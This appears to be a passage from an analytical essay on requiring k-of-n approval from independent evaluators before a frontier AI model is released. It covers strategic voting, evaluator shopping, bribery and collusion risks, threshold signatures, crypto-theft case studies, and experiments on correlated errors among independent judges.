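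The other two can reason in the same way, however, so their clearances are worth less. In equilibrium, each evaluator clears the model after an alarm with a probability m that makes it indifferent between clearing and objecting:

((0.9 + 0.1m) / (0.2 + 0.8m))² × (0.1 / 0.8) = 1.

This gives m = 0.155, so each evaluator now clears 32 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent. The panel's false clearance rate rises from 0.008 to 0.034, and its false hold rate falls from 0.271 to 0.233. Adding evaluators raises the false clearance rate further, to 0.077 with twelve, because each evaluator weighs its own warning result against more clearances from the others. Under a 2-of-3 rule, honest voting is an equilibrium at this loss ratio, and the sum of the two error rates is half what it is with strategic voting under a unanimity rule.

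The ratio of 2.53 is also the point above which unanimity becomes the best rule for three evaluators. So if evaluators weigh the errors as the public does, and the danger is serious enough to justify unanimity, they have no reason to ignore their alarms. They may have a reason if they weigh the errors differently, perhaps because holding a model annoys a client they depend on. Under a unanimity rule, honest voting also requires a higher ratio in larger panels, and with five evaluators the ratio must be above 51. If half of the misses have a common cause while mistaken objections are independent, no ratio makes honest voting an equilibrium under 3-of-3.

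A testing organization could plausibly make a milder version of this calculation. An evaluator with a borderline result might hear that two respected groups found nothing and decide that its own result was noise.

### Discussion and published reasons

Coughlan defended unanimity by adding two features of real trials to the voting model, mistrials and communication. A jury that cannot agree usually produces a mistrial, which may not end the case. A hold can also be temporary, since the developer may fix the AI model or answer the objection and come back, so a false hold does less harm. In the example with a ratio of 1, evaluators would vote honestly again if a temporary hold did less than about 40 percent as much harm as a permanent one.

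Communication helps if the members want similar things. According to *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006), Coughlan showed that jurors who take a straw poll before the real vote reveal their information truthfully only if their preferences are close enough. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the same set-up in an experiment and found that people tended to reveal what they knew, though less fully than Coughlan's theory predicts.

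Requiring unanimity makes open discussion harder. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) shows that a unanimity rule can support full disclosure only if all members know that they always share the same preferences. A government institute, a charity and a commercial laboratory would probably not meet that condition. An evaluator that worries more than the others about wrongly holding back a model might play down an ambiguous result, because any one of them could use it to block the release.

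Gerardi and Yariv allowed any form of discussion before the vote and found that all rules short of unanimity can then produce the same set of outcomes. Members can agree on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it, so no single vote can change the result. If five evaluators talk freely, the choice between 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 might therefore matter less than the error table suggests. However, the finding only covers which outcomes are possible, and the rule could still influence which one occurs.

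These jury models assume that voters care about the decision and not about how they voted. An evaluator that signs a public verdict and gives its reasons also cares how it voted. If it clears a model after an alarm, it must either disclose the alarm or risk its reputation by concealing it. It bears that risk whether or not its vote is decisive, so the jurors' reasoning applies much less to it. Discussion still makes evaluators less independent, but they could reduce this effect by filing written findings before they talk.

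### Choosing the evaluators

In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) studied sponsors, such as an author with a manuscript or a company issuing securities, who need a certifier to persuade others of a product's worth. The sponsor chooses a certifier, knowing that some are more lenient than others. The certifier examines the product and may endorse it, refuse or ask for changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users, so the sponsor has some reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

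A sponsor with a more attractive product can choose a friendlier certifier. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found this pattern in technical standard setting, where better standards tended to go through friendlier bodies. This may be harmless where the only concern is quality for users. In Lerner and Tirole's working paper, regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation of attractive ones makes society worse off.

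That conclusion does not carry over well to frontier AI. A company buying access to a model will ask for evidence that it is useful. If the model also helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will not be customers, so their interests have little influence on which certifier the developer needs. Customers may also want the most capable models whatever the evaluators think, so the developers of those models would have the least need for a demanding certifier.

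Requiring every evaluator on a fixed panel to agree stops a developer from relying on whichever one approves, but it doesn't stop the developer from choosing the panel. Suppose six evaluators are available, of whom three are strict and each miss 10 percent of dangers, and three are lenient and each miss 40 percent. If all three members of a panel must approve and their errors are independent, a randomly drawn panel misses 1.2 percent of dangers on average. A panel of the three lenient evaluators still meets the requirement but misses 6.4 percent.

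A developer could also take the unchanged model to a new panel after a hold, if the rules allow it. Suppose the new evaluators have the same 20 percent miss rate as the original ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance that at least one of the two panels clears a dangerous model is then 19.7 percent, about the same as with a single evaluator. So the rules have to specify who appoints the panel and what counts as a new submission. Random assignment would prevent the developer from choosing lenient evaluators, and an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, tried it together with other reforms.

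### Forcing a release and blocking one

Someone could still sway the members of an independently appointed panel. If a release needs approval from k of n evaluators, a party must sway k of them to force a release, or n − k + 1 to block one, since that leaves only k − 1 who could approve it. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, raising k makes a release harder to force but easier to block.

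The probabilities in the table assume that a party trying to sway the panel succeeds with each evaluator separately with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Needed to force | Needed to block | Chance of forcing | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.410 |

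A developer might want to force a release, as might its investors and officials who want the model for defence or fear falling behind another country. A rival developer might want to block a release because the delay could gain it months. Officials might want to block one because they are in a dispute with the company or want concessions from it on another matter. On a panel of CAISI, UK AISI and a private evaluator, a US administration that controlled CAISI's verdict could block any release on its own under a 3-of-3 rule, but would have to win over one more evaluator under a 2-of-3 rule.

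*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that three voters can be cheaper to bribe than one. Suppose three evaluators all oppose a release that needs approval from two of them. The developer promises each evaluator a tiny favour for approving the model, plus full compensation for the consequences if that evaluator's vote proves decisive. If the other two vote the same way, an evaluator cannot change the result and gains by taking the favour. If they split, its vote is decisive and the compensation covers its loss. Each evaluator therefore does better by approving the model, however the others vote. All three approve it, so no vote is decisive and the developer pays almost nothing.

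In Dal Bó's model, a developer cannot use this scheme to force a release cheaply under a 3-of-3 rule, because every clearance is decisive and the developer would have to compensate all three evaluators. But a rival can use the scheme to block a release at almost no cost. The rival needs only one objection, so it promises to compensate each evaluator if that evaluator is the only one to object. All three then object, and the rival owes them nothing.

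The scheme works only if the briber can see the votes and will keep an elaborate promise. A briber who can pay only for a vote or for the final decision must fully compensate two of the three members under a 2-of-3 rule. The scheme also becomes more expensive if casting a bad vote harms the evaluator, for example by damaging their reputation. Secret voting would hide the votes from the briber but remove that risk to reputation. By Dal Bó's formulas, open voting protects a 2-of-3 panel better than secret voting when the personal harm from casting a bad vote exceeds two-thirds of what each member loses from the bad decision. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than the evaluators, so open voting is probably the better choice.

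Dividing work among regulators is another defence against collusion. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assumed that regulators may act in their own interest and make secret deals with the firm they regulate. They found that splitting tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can reduce each one's freedom to make wasteful deals, when regulators offer only deals that the firm would accept whatever it is hiding. Because these regulators divide the work, as biology and cyber evaluators do when each covers a different danger, the result supports giving evaluators separate tasks more than asking several of them the same question.

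### When influence reaches several evaluators at once

The probabilities in the table hold only if evaluators are swayed independently. If half of each evaluator's 0.1 chance of giving in comes from something all three share, such as a funder or client, the chance of forcing a release rises from 0.001 to 0.050 under 3-of-3 and from 0.028 to 0.058 under 2-of-3. The chance of blocking a release under 3-of-3 falls from 0.271 to 0.192, because evaluators more often give in together. Unanimity therefore gives little more protection than a 2-of-3 rule against a party with influence over all three evaluators.

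Several evaluators can come under the same influence without a bribe. If three evaluators depend on one developer for access to unreleased models, cutting off one warns the other two. Staff at any of the evaluators may be reluctant to object if they hope to work for that developer later. METR refuses money from frontier labs, which removes one such tie, but it still needs access. A government that licensed or funded every private evaluator would have similar influence over the panel, and could use it to block releases as well as to force them. A regulator checking for independence should therefore ask who could harm or reward k of the evaluators at once, which is enough to approve a release, and who could do the same to n − k + 1 of them, which is enough to block one.

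Evaluators can also influence one another. In *Consensus building* (2007), a sponsor needs every member of a group to approve a project and decides who gets the detailed evidence. Each member can reject the project, approve it unread, or spend resources investigating whether it would benefit them. The sponsor looks for a member whose approval will persuade the rest. An enthusiast's approval would not persuade them, because they know an enthusiast would approve without checking. The sponsor does better with a moderate sceptic whose interests are close to the other members' interests.

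For example, suppose gains and losses are equally large and an investigation costs a fifth of the possible gain. One member thinks the project has a 15 percent chance of benefiting her. Alone, she would reject it without investigating. Now suppose a second member also has a veto and sees a 25 percent chance of benefiting himself, and anything good for her is also good for him. He is willing to investigate. If he approves, her estimate rises to 15/25, or 60 percent, and she approves without investigating. Adding the second veto raises the chance of approval from zero to 25 percent.

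A developer could do something similar by giving one respected evaluator deep access and showing its clearance to the other two. The model would then have three approvals based on one investigation. Sealing the verdicts might not help. Under unanimity, an evaluator's vote matters only if the others approve, so an evaluator that has done no work can presume that they did. A more direct remedy is to give every evaluator its own right of access and require each to publish the tests behind its verdict. Even in *Consensus building*, members who can compel the sponsor to share evidence always want at least as much as the sponsor would choose to provide, and sometimes more.

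## Threshold cryptography and the enforcement of k-of-n approval

A k-of-n rule has little effect if a developer can release its model without k clearances. A law can punish such a release, but cryptography can sometimes prevent it. Some computer operations require a secret key, and several parties can share control of that key. Engineers already protect software updates, websites and money this way.

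### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1.

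Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Arithmetic is modulo 11, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. The holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (from 13) and 5 (from 16).

Holders 1 and 2 subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. Holders 2 and 3 get the same slope from 5 − 2 and take two steps back from 2, reaching −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so they subtract their shares to get 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, and halve it to get the same slope of 3.

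A single holder learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 4, the slope would be 6, and if the secret were 9, the slope would be 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope, so more computing power would not help holder 1 find the secret.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret. A new line, 7 + 5x, gives the holders 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would calculate the secret as 3 instead of 7. A panel could replace its shares this way when an evaluator leaves. The dealer can give some holders more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company cheque needs three shares, and the president has three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. A release gate could give a government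 evaluator two shares, but anyone who captured that evaluator would then get both.

For an AI model, the secret could be the key to an encrypted copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But to use the key, the holders must combine their shares on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can keep the key and use it again without further approval.

### Signing without assembling the key

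A threshold signature avoids this problem. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file and that anyone can check with the matching public key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a way for k holders to produce one signature from their shares without reassembling the private key.

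The signature includes the number r + c × s, where s is the private key, r is a random number used once, and c is a number that depends on the file. With the shares above, s equals twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share. Because this is a simple sum, each holder can calculate a separate part of the signature.

In this example, c is 4. Holder 1 picks the random number 6 and sends 6 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 86, which is 9 modulo 11. Holder 2 picks 3 and sends 3 − 4 × 2 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The two parts add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 9 (6 + 3) would get the same result, since 9 + 4 × 7 = 37, which is also 4 modulo 11. The signature is therefore valid, although nobody has calculated the key. Since c changes with the file, nobody can move the signature to a different file. FROST uses enormous numbers, and gives each signer two random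 numbers instead of one to prevent a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.

In the simplest set-up, a trusted dealer creates the whole key, splits it into shares, hands them out and deletes the original. A developer in that role could keep a copy and forge every later clearance. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly.

Two features of FROST make it poorly suited to a release gate. First, the finished signature looks like a single signer's, so the public cannot tell which evaluators approved. The previous section gave reasons to prefer open verdicts, so separate signatures, counted one by one, would suit a panel better. Second, FROST stalls if a chosen signer refuses to take part or sends a faulty share. Connolly and colleagues suggest removing such a participant from future runs. That is sensible for a broken server, but an evaluator that withholds its signature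 may be objecting to the model, and removing it would be a form of evaluator shopping.

### When key holders are absent

A higher threshold makes unauthorized use harder, but it also makes it harder to act when holders are missing. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for protecting a key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, holders can still recover the key after any two shares are lost, and an attacker who copies any two of the others cannot reconstruct it.

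Suppose each of seven holders has an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable, and a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of stealing each share. With a threshold of three, the thief succeeds 2.6 percent of the time and the holders fail to assemble a quorum 0.02 percent of the time. With a threshold of four, both probabilities are 0.27 percent. With a threshold of five, the thief succeeds 0.02 percent of the time and the holders fail to assemble a quorum 2.6 percent of the time.

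The internet's root key is used to authenticate the top level of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds. Three of seven holders must take part before the operator can use the key, and five of seven must take part to recover the separate key that protects the backups. The holders come from separate organizations that are not affiliated with the bodies that run the root zone. The policy publishes the PIN for their smartcards, 11223344, so the protection depends on physical control of the cards.

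The holders normally travel to one of two secure sites in the United States every three months for a public signing ceremony. Davies, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, describes two emergencies in 2020. In February, a safe would not open the day before a ceremony, and drilling into it took about 20 hours. Then the pandemic kept the holders from travelling to the April ceremony.

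Four holders transferred their credentials to the operator's staff, who acted for them. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three, to avoid needing another ceremony that year. ICANN, which is responsible for the domain name system, acknowledged that spreading the holders around the world lowers risk in normal times but had made this ceremony hard to hold. The 0.02 percent in the example assumes that absences are independent, but the pandemic was a common cause of absence.

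The staff now had more than the three credentials needed, although the outside holders were there partly to check the operator. ICANN's board approved the change, and the holders watched remotely while the ceremony streamed online, so the exception was public and probably reasonable. But the machines would have accepted the same cards from anyone, and only the organization's procedures kept insiders and outsiders separate. IANA's current policy requires emergency procedures for a shortage of holders.

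The arrangement still works. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the operators began signing with a new root key on schedule in October 2026, although ICANN was looking into reports that some systems had been affected.

In an AI release gate, a missing signature would look the same whether an evaluator had found a danger, lost its key or run out of money. Evaluators would therefore need to sign refusals as well as clearances, and the rule would need a procedure, fixed in advance, for replacing an evaluator that cannot act. If the developer could declare an emergency and nominate the substitute, it could bypass the panel.

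### Software updates and website certificates

The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software securely, uses separate signatures. According to its *Roles and metadata*, a signed root file lists the trusted keys for each role and the signature threshold, which is the minimum number of keys that must sign. A second signature from the same key does not count toward the threshold. The user's computer checks the signatures before making an update available to install.

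A thief with fewer keys than the threshold cannot push out a malicious update, and the remaining holders can replace the stolen keys. If the thief reaches the threshold for the root role, The Update Framework advises assuming that the thief has already installed malware, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

Sigstore, a project that helps programmers sign open-source software, adopted this framework in 2021. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* names five original key holders: two from Red Hat and one each from Google, New York University and Purdue University. Any change requires three of the five. Because the threshold counts keys rather than organizations, an attacker who controlled Red Hat's two keys would have needed a key from only one other organization. An AI release gate could avoid this by requiring signatures from k different organizations and defining when two organizations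 count as one.

Google Chrome has a rule of this kind for website certificates, the files that let a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires each certificate to have signed receipts from two public logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days. These logs record certificates so that anyone can look for fraudulent ones. At least two of the logs must have different operators, which in practice means operators with separate entries on Google's list.

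Separate operators can still fail together. Hardenize (2021), a web security company, pointed out that most logs ran the same software, so one serious flaw could compromise several. A government could also compel operators in the same country to cooperate. A receipt is only a promise that the log will publish the certificate, so a certificate issuer and two log operators could together produce a certificate that had valid receipts but that nobody else could find. Google responded by checking a sample of receipts against the logs. A regulator could similarly check some of the evaluators' signed clearances against the test records.

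Log operators do not judge whether a certificate deserves approval, so their role differs from that of evaluators, but a public log might still help against evaluator shopping. If developers had to record each model before testing began, everyone could see when a developer took a model to a second panel after the first had put it on hold. The log would identify the model by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so somebody would still have to decide whether a slightly altered model was a new submission.

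Chrome stops enforcing its Certificate Transparency requirement if the browser's copy of the log list is more than 70 days old. The Update Framework's signed files also expire, but the user's software can refuse expired files. A release gate likewise needs a rule for approvals that have expired or can't be checked. If approving an unsafe model is the greater worry, the gate should block the release, even though a lost key or a broken server could then hold back a safe model.

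### Ronin and Bybit

In March 2022 an attacker stole 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked USDC from Ronin, a payment network built for the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine validators, the computers that sign transactions. According to Fortune (2022), the attacker controlled four validators run by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, and one linked to Axie DAO, an associated organization.

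The attacker obtained the fifth approval without a separate break-in. According to a statement carried by ChainCatcher, Axie DAO's validator was put on an approved list in November 2021 so that Sky Mavis could distribute free transactions. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the validator from the list, so an attacker inside Sky Mavis's systems could obtain Axie DAO's signature too. Breaking into one company was therefore enough to meet the 5-of-9 rule.

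The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw money, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). All the signatures were valid, so the signature check would not have raised an alarm. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine and planning to add validators. An attacker who had compromised Sky Mavis's four keys would then need four more instead of one, but any two holders could block every withdrawal. Giving Sky Mavis fewer keys would also have addressed the concentration of keys, without making withdrawals so easy to block.

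In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, by the FBI's estimate, in a transaction that the required signers had approved themselves. The attackers had tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed transfers. The page showed a routine transfer, but the instruction the signers authorized gave the attackers control of the wallet. Requiring more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page.

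The FROST specification (Connolly et al.) recommends that signers check each message against the application's own rules, so that they do not sign whatever someone sends them. For an AI evaluator, the message would be the hash of a model. An evaluator that holds the weights can compute the hash itself, but one that tests the model remotely has to trust the developer's claim that the hash belongs to the model it tested. UK AISI had a similar problem with the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

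A hash of the weights alone would also leave out safeguards that are separate from the model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's biological filters. The evaluators would have to sign the weights, filters and settings together, and a version with weaker filters would need its own clearance.

Even evaluators who know exactly what they are signing may not have tested the model. Three valid signatures prove that three keys were used to approve it, but all three approvals could rest on a single investigation. Cryptography can help a little if each evaluator publishes a hash of its report before any of them sees the others' findings, then releases the report later. Anyone could then confirm that the report had not changed, but the evaluators could still have conferred before publishing the hashes.

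### Certificates, weights and chips

The most direct application to AI would be a release certificate that names the approved model and configuration, carries signatures from k evaluators and expires after a set time. Cloud companies and business customers could set their systems to refuse any model without one. The Update Framework already does most of this for ordinary software. However, such a certificate would currently have nothing to enforce at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies keep the release decision for themselves.

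A certificate also binds only those who check it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can skip the check, so law or contract would have to require it to obey the panel. The signatures would then only prevent anyone from forging an approval or applying it to a different model. That is a modest gain if a regulator can telephone three evaluators, but it is more useful when thousands of companies in different countries need to check approvals automatically.

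Under shared custody of the weights, the developer would encrypt the model, and k of n evaluators would have to cooperate to decrypt it. This could protect a stored copy from thieves, but it would not restrain the developer, which had the unencrypted weights when it trained the model. Binding the developer would require keeping the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, under an administrator other than the developer. Some AI chips can already keep data encrypted outside a protected area, but shared control over a whole training run is a much larger undertaking and would also make the developer's ordinary research harder.

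Other proposals put the control in the chips. Under chip licensing, an AI chip would work at full capacity only with a current signed licence, which could require signatures from k of n parties. Withholding the licence could stop a data centre from computing, but a simple licence would not distinguish a cleared model from an uncleared one. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a secure processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that checks more specific rules before the chip does its work. In principle, one rule could allow the chip to run a large model only if k evaluators have signed the model's hash. In 2025 this was still a design proposal, and chips without the mechanism would run any model.

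Licences and certificates that expire could require evaluators to keep agreeing after a model is released. The root key's operators do something similar, since each of their signatures is normally valid for at most 21 days. Evaluators who discovered a danger after release could decline to renew, and the model would stop on every system that enforced the expiry date. But evaluators able to block a renewal could also shut down a service that hospitals or companies depended on. Signing renewals far in advance, as the root key's operators did in 2020, would reduce that risk but delay the effect of any later objection.

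None of this works well once someone has copied the weights. A person with an unencrypted copy can run it on ordinary hardware and ignore certificates, and changing the key to the original file does not affect the copy. Controls in chips could still restrict copies, but only if the model needs chips that have those controls. A smaller model, or one compressed to run on cheaper machines, might not need them. A developer that intends to publish its weights would need all k clearances before the upload, because revoking them afterwards would stop only the users whose systems still check for them.

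## Controlled comparisons of independent judges

Signatures cannot show whether one evaluator would have caught what another missed. Researchers in other fields have studied that question by giving the same task to separate people, including student programmers, conference reviewers, nurses and pollution auditors, and comparing the results. None of these people faced a decision much like the release of an AI model, but the results suggest roughly how far real judges differ from what the earlier calculations assume.

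### Programs that failed together

Eckhardt and Lee warned about joint failures in N-version programming, a method computer scientists proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams each write their own version of the same program, and the majority result becomes the output. With three versions, this is a 2-of-3 rule.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all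 of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already survived several million tests.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

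Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority of three failed on about 40. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, a majority of three would have failed on about one input per million if failures were independent, so the actual rate was nearly 40 times higher.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Programs from different universities also shared failures, so different backgrounds did not prevent them.

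Programs also sometimes failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes, even in apparently unrelated parts of the code, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of inputs that are hard for everyone. To tell whether two evaluators overlook the same dangers, a regulator would therefore need a record of which faults each had missed, because comparing descriptions of their test methods would not reveal this.

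The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small. They argued that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own experiment, six programs in six languages had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

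Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA experiment had never tested independence, because it counted identical faults rather than how often programs failed on the same input. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. One of their critics had taken part in that experiment. The reply is one side's account, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame Knight and Leveson's finding on careless students at two universities.

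Both sides used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this particular problem. They also pointed out that almost nobody had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing of one program. The case for an agreement requirement has the same gap. Three evaluators with 18 days each might find more than one evaluator with 54 days, but these experiments do not show that they would.

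*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs, written in different languages by different companies' tools, made the same geometrical error. They calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

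Majority voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no trio failed on more than 419. Voting therefore suppressed the errors of one very bad program but left the most common shared error in place, much as the beta-factor model predicts.

### Two committees for the same paper

Judging a scientific paper is less clear-cut than checking whether a program matches a reference. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how often separate committees agree on the same paper. In 2014, its organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 percent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other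 accepted 44, but there were only 22 papers that both accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. One committee rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35.1 percent, so expert review eliminated only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

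According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these are still the only two direct measurements of this kind. Huang used public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another machine learning conference, and got 20 to 25 percent for 2017 to 2025. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, so the true figure for ICLR may be higher.

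When judges disagree this often, the number of papers accepted depends heavily on the rule. In 2021, a single committee accepted about 200 of the 882 papers. Requiring both committees to agree would have reduced that to 99, and accepting any paper that either committee liked would have raised it to 302. The conference used the lenient rule, except that it rejected four papers in which one committee had found a fatal flaw. Rejecting a good paper delays its authors by some months, and accepting papers leniently did little harm.

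If every paper deserved either acceptance or rejection, one of the two committees was wrong about each of the 203 disputed papers, and their average error rate was at least 11.5 percent. It could be much higher, because papers that both committees misjudged do not show up as disagreements. Shared errors are hidden in the same way on any panel whose members can only be compared with one another.

There is probably no right answer when reviewers judge a conference paper. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They then compared the scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected ones, so reviewers seemed better at recognizing weak work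 than at ranking good work. Citations are a crude measure of quality. Still, Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, because two committees that both judged papers by the length of their reference lists would agree with each other but be wrong.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers why the committees had disagreed. In 48 percent of responses, the reviewer considered the paper borderline. In 45 percent, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and only 7 percent thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. These are the cases that would justify adding a second evaluator at a release gate. The two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers, so agreement within one panel is weak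 evidence of what another panel would decide.

Reviewers could also flag papers for possible ethical problems. This resembles safety evaluation more closely than ranking papers does, because reviewers are looking for the few papers that raise a concern. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers appeared on both lists. An ethics review would therefore cover 42 papers if one committee's flag were enough to trigger it, but only three if both committees had to flag a paper. Reviewers were unsure what they should flag, so a more precise question might have produced more overlap.

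The researchers who submitted papers also affected the comparison. The organizers had asked them to answer both committees, but some put more effort into the copy that seemed more likely to succeed. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. A developer that needed clearance from two of three evaluators could similarly give its best technical support to the two who seemed most favourable.

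### When two readers of a mammogram disagree

Breast screening programmes face a similar choice of rule, but the stakes of a missed case are much higher. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If only one sees something suspicious, the programme can recall the woman for further tests, ask the two readers to reach a consensus, or let a third reader decide. Recalling a woman whenever either reader sees something suspicious is equivalent to requiring all evaluators to agree before an AI model is cleared.

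To compare the rules using illustrative rates, suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. Suppose also that each reader misses 20 percent of the cancers and wrongly recalls 5 percent of the healthy women, and that the readers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Cancers found, of 60 | Healthy women recalled, of 9,940 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 48 | 497 |
| Recall if either reader objects | 58 | 969 |
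| Third reader arbitrates | 54 | 72 |
| Consensus | 38 to 58 | 25 to 969 |

Recalling a woman whenever either reader wants to finds the most cancers but also causes the most false recalls. Arbitration misses four of the cancers that this rule finds but spares about 900 healthy women a recall. It also adds fairly little work, because the third reader sees only the disputed cases, just under a tenth of the total here. The result of consensus depends on which reader gives way. If the readers always drop a recall that only one of them wanted, they find fewer cancers than a single reader would. If the senior reader always prevails, the programme is paying for another reader who doesn't affect the result.

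In practice, both readers will tend to overlook the same faint cancers and worry about the same harmless shadows, so a second reader finds fewer extra cancers, and arbitration prevents fewer false recalls, than shown in the table. For a release gate, two evaluators could test every model, with a third called in only if they disagree. This would reduce testing but delay disputed models.

### Second checks that are not independent

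Two judges are harder to keep independent on a hospital ward, where they stand next to each other, than in a screening programme, where the second radiologist can read the images without knowing what the first one saw. Many children's hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose of medicine before a child receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of one such hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know this then compared the dose with the patient's medical record to identify errors.

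Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did some form of complete double-check for 93.5 percent of these doses, but the check was independent for only 36 of them, or 1.0 percent. In nearly all the other checks, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which Westbrook and colleagues call a "primed" check. A nurse who hears "this is five milligrams, isn't it?" can confirm the number without working it out.

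Double-checks were not clearly associated with errors where policy required them. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Too few of the checks were independent to show whether independent checks would have done better. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses.

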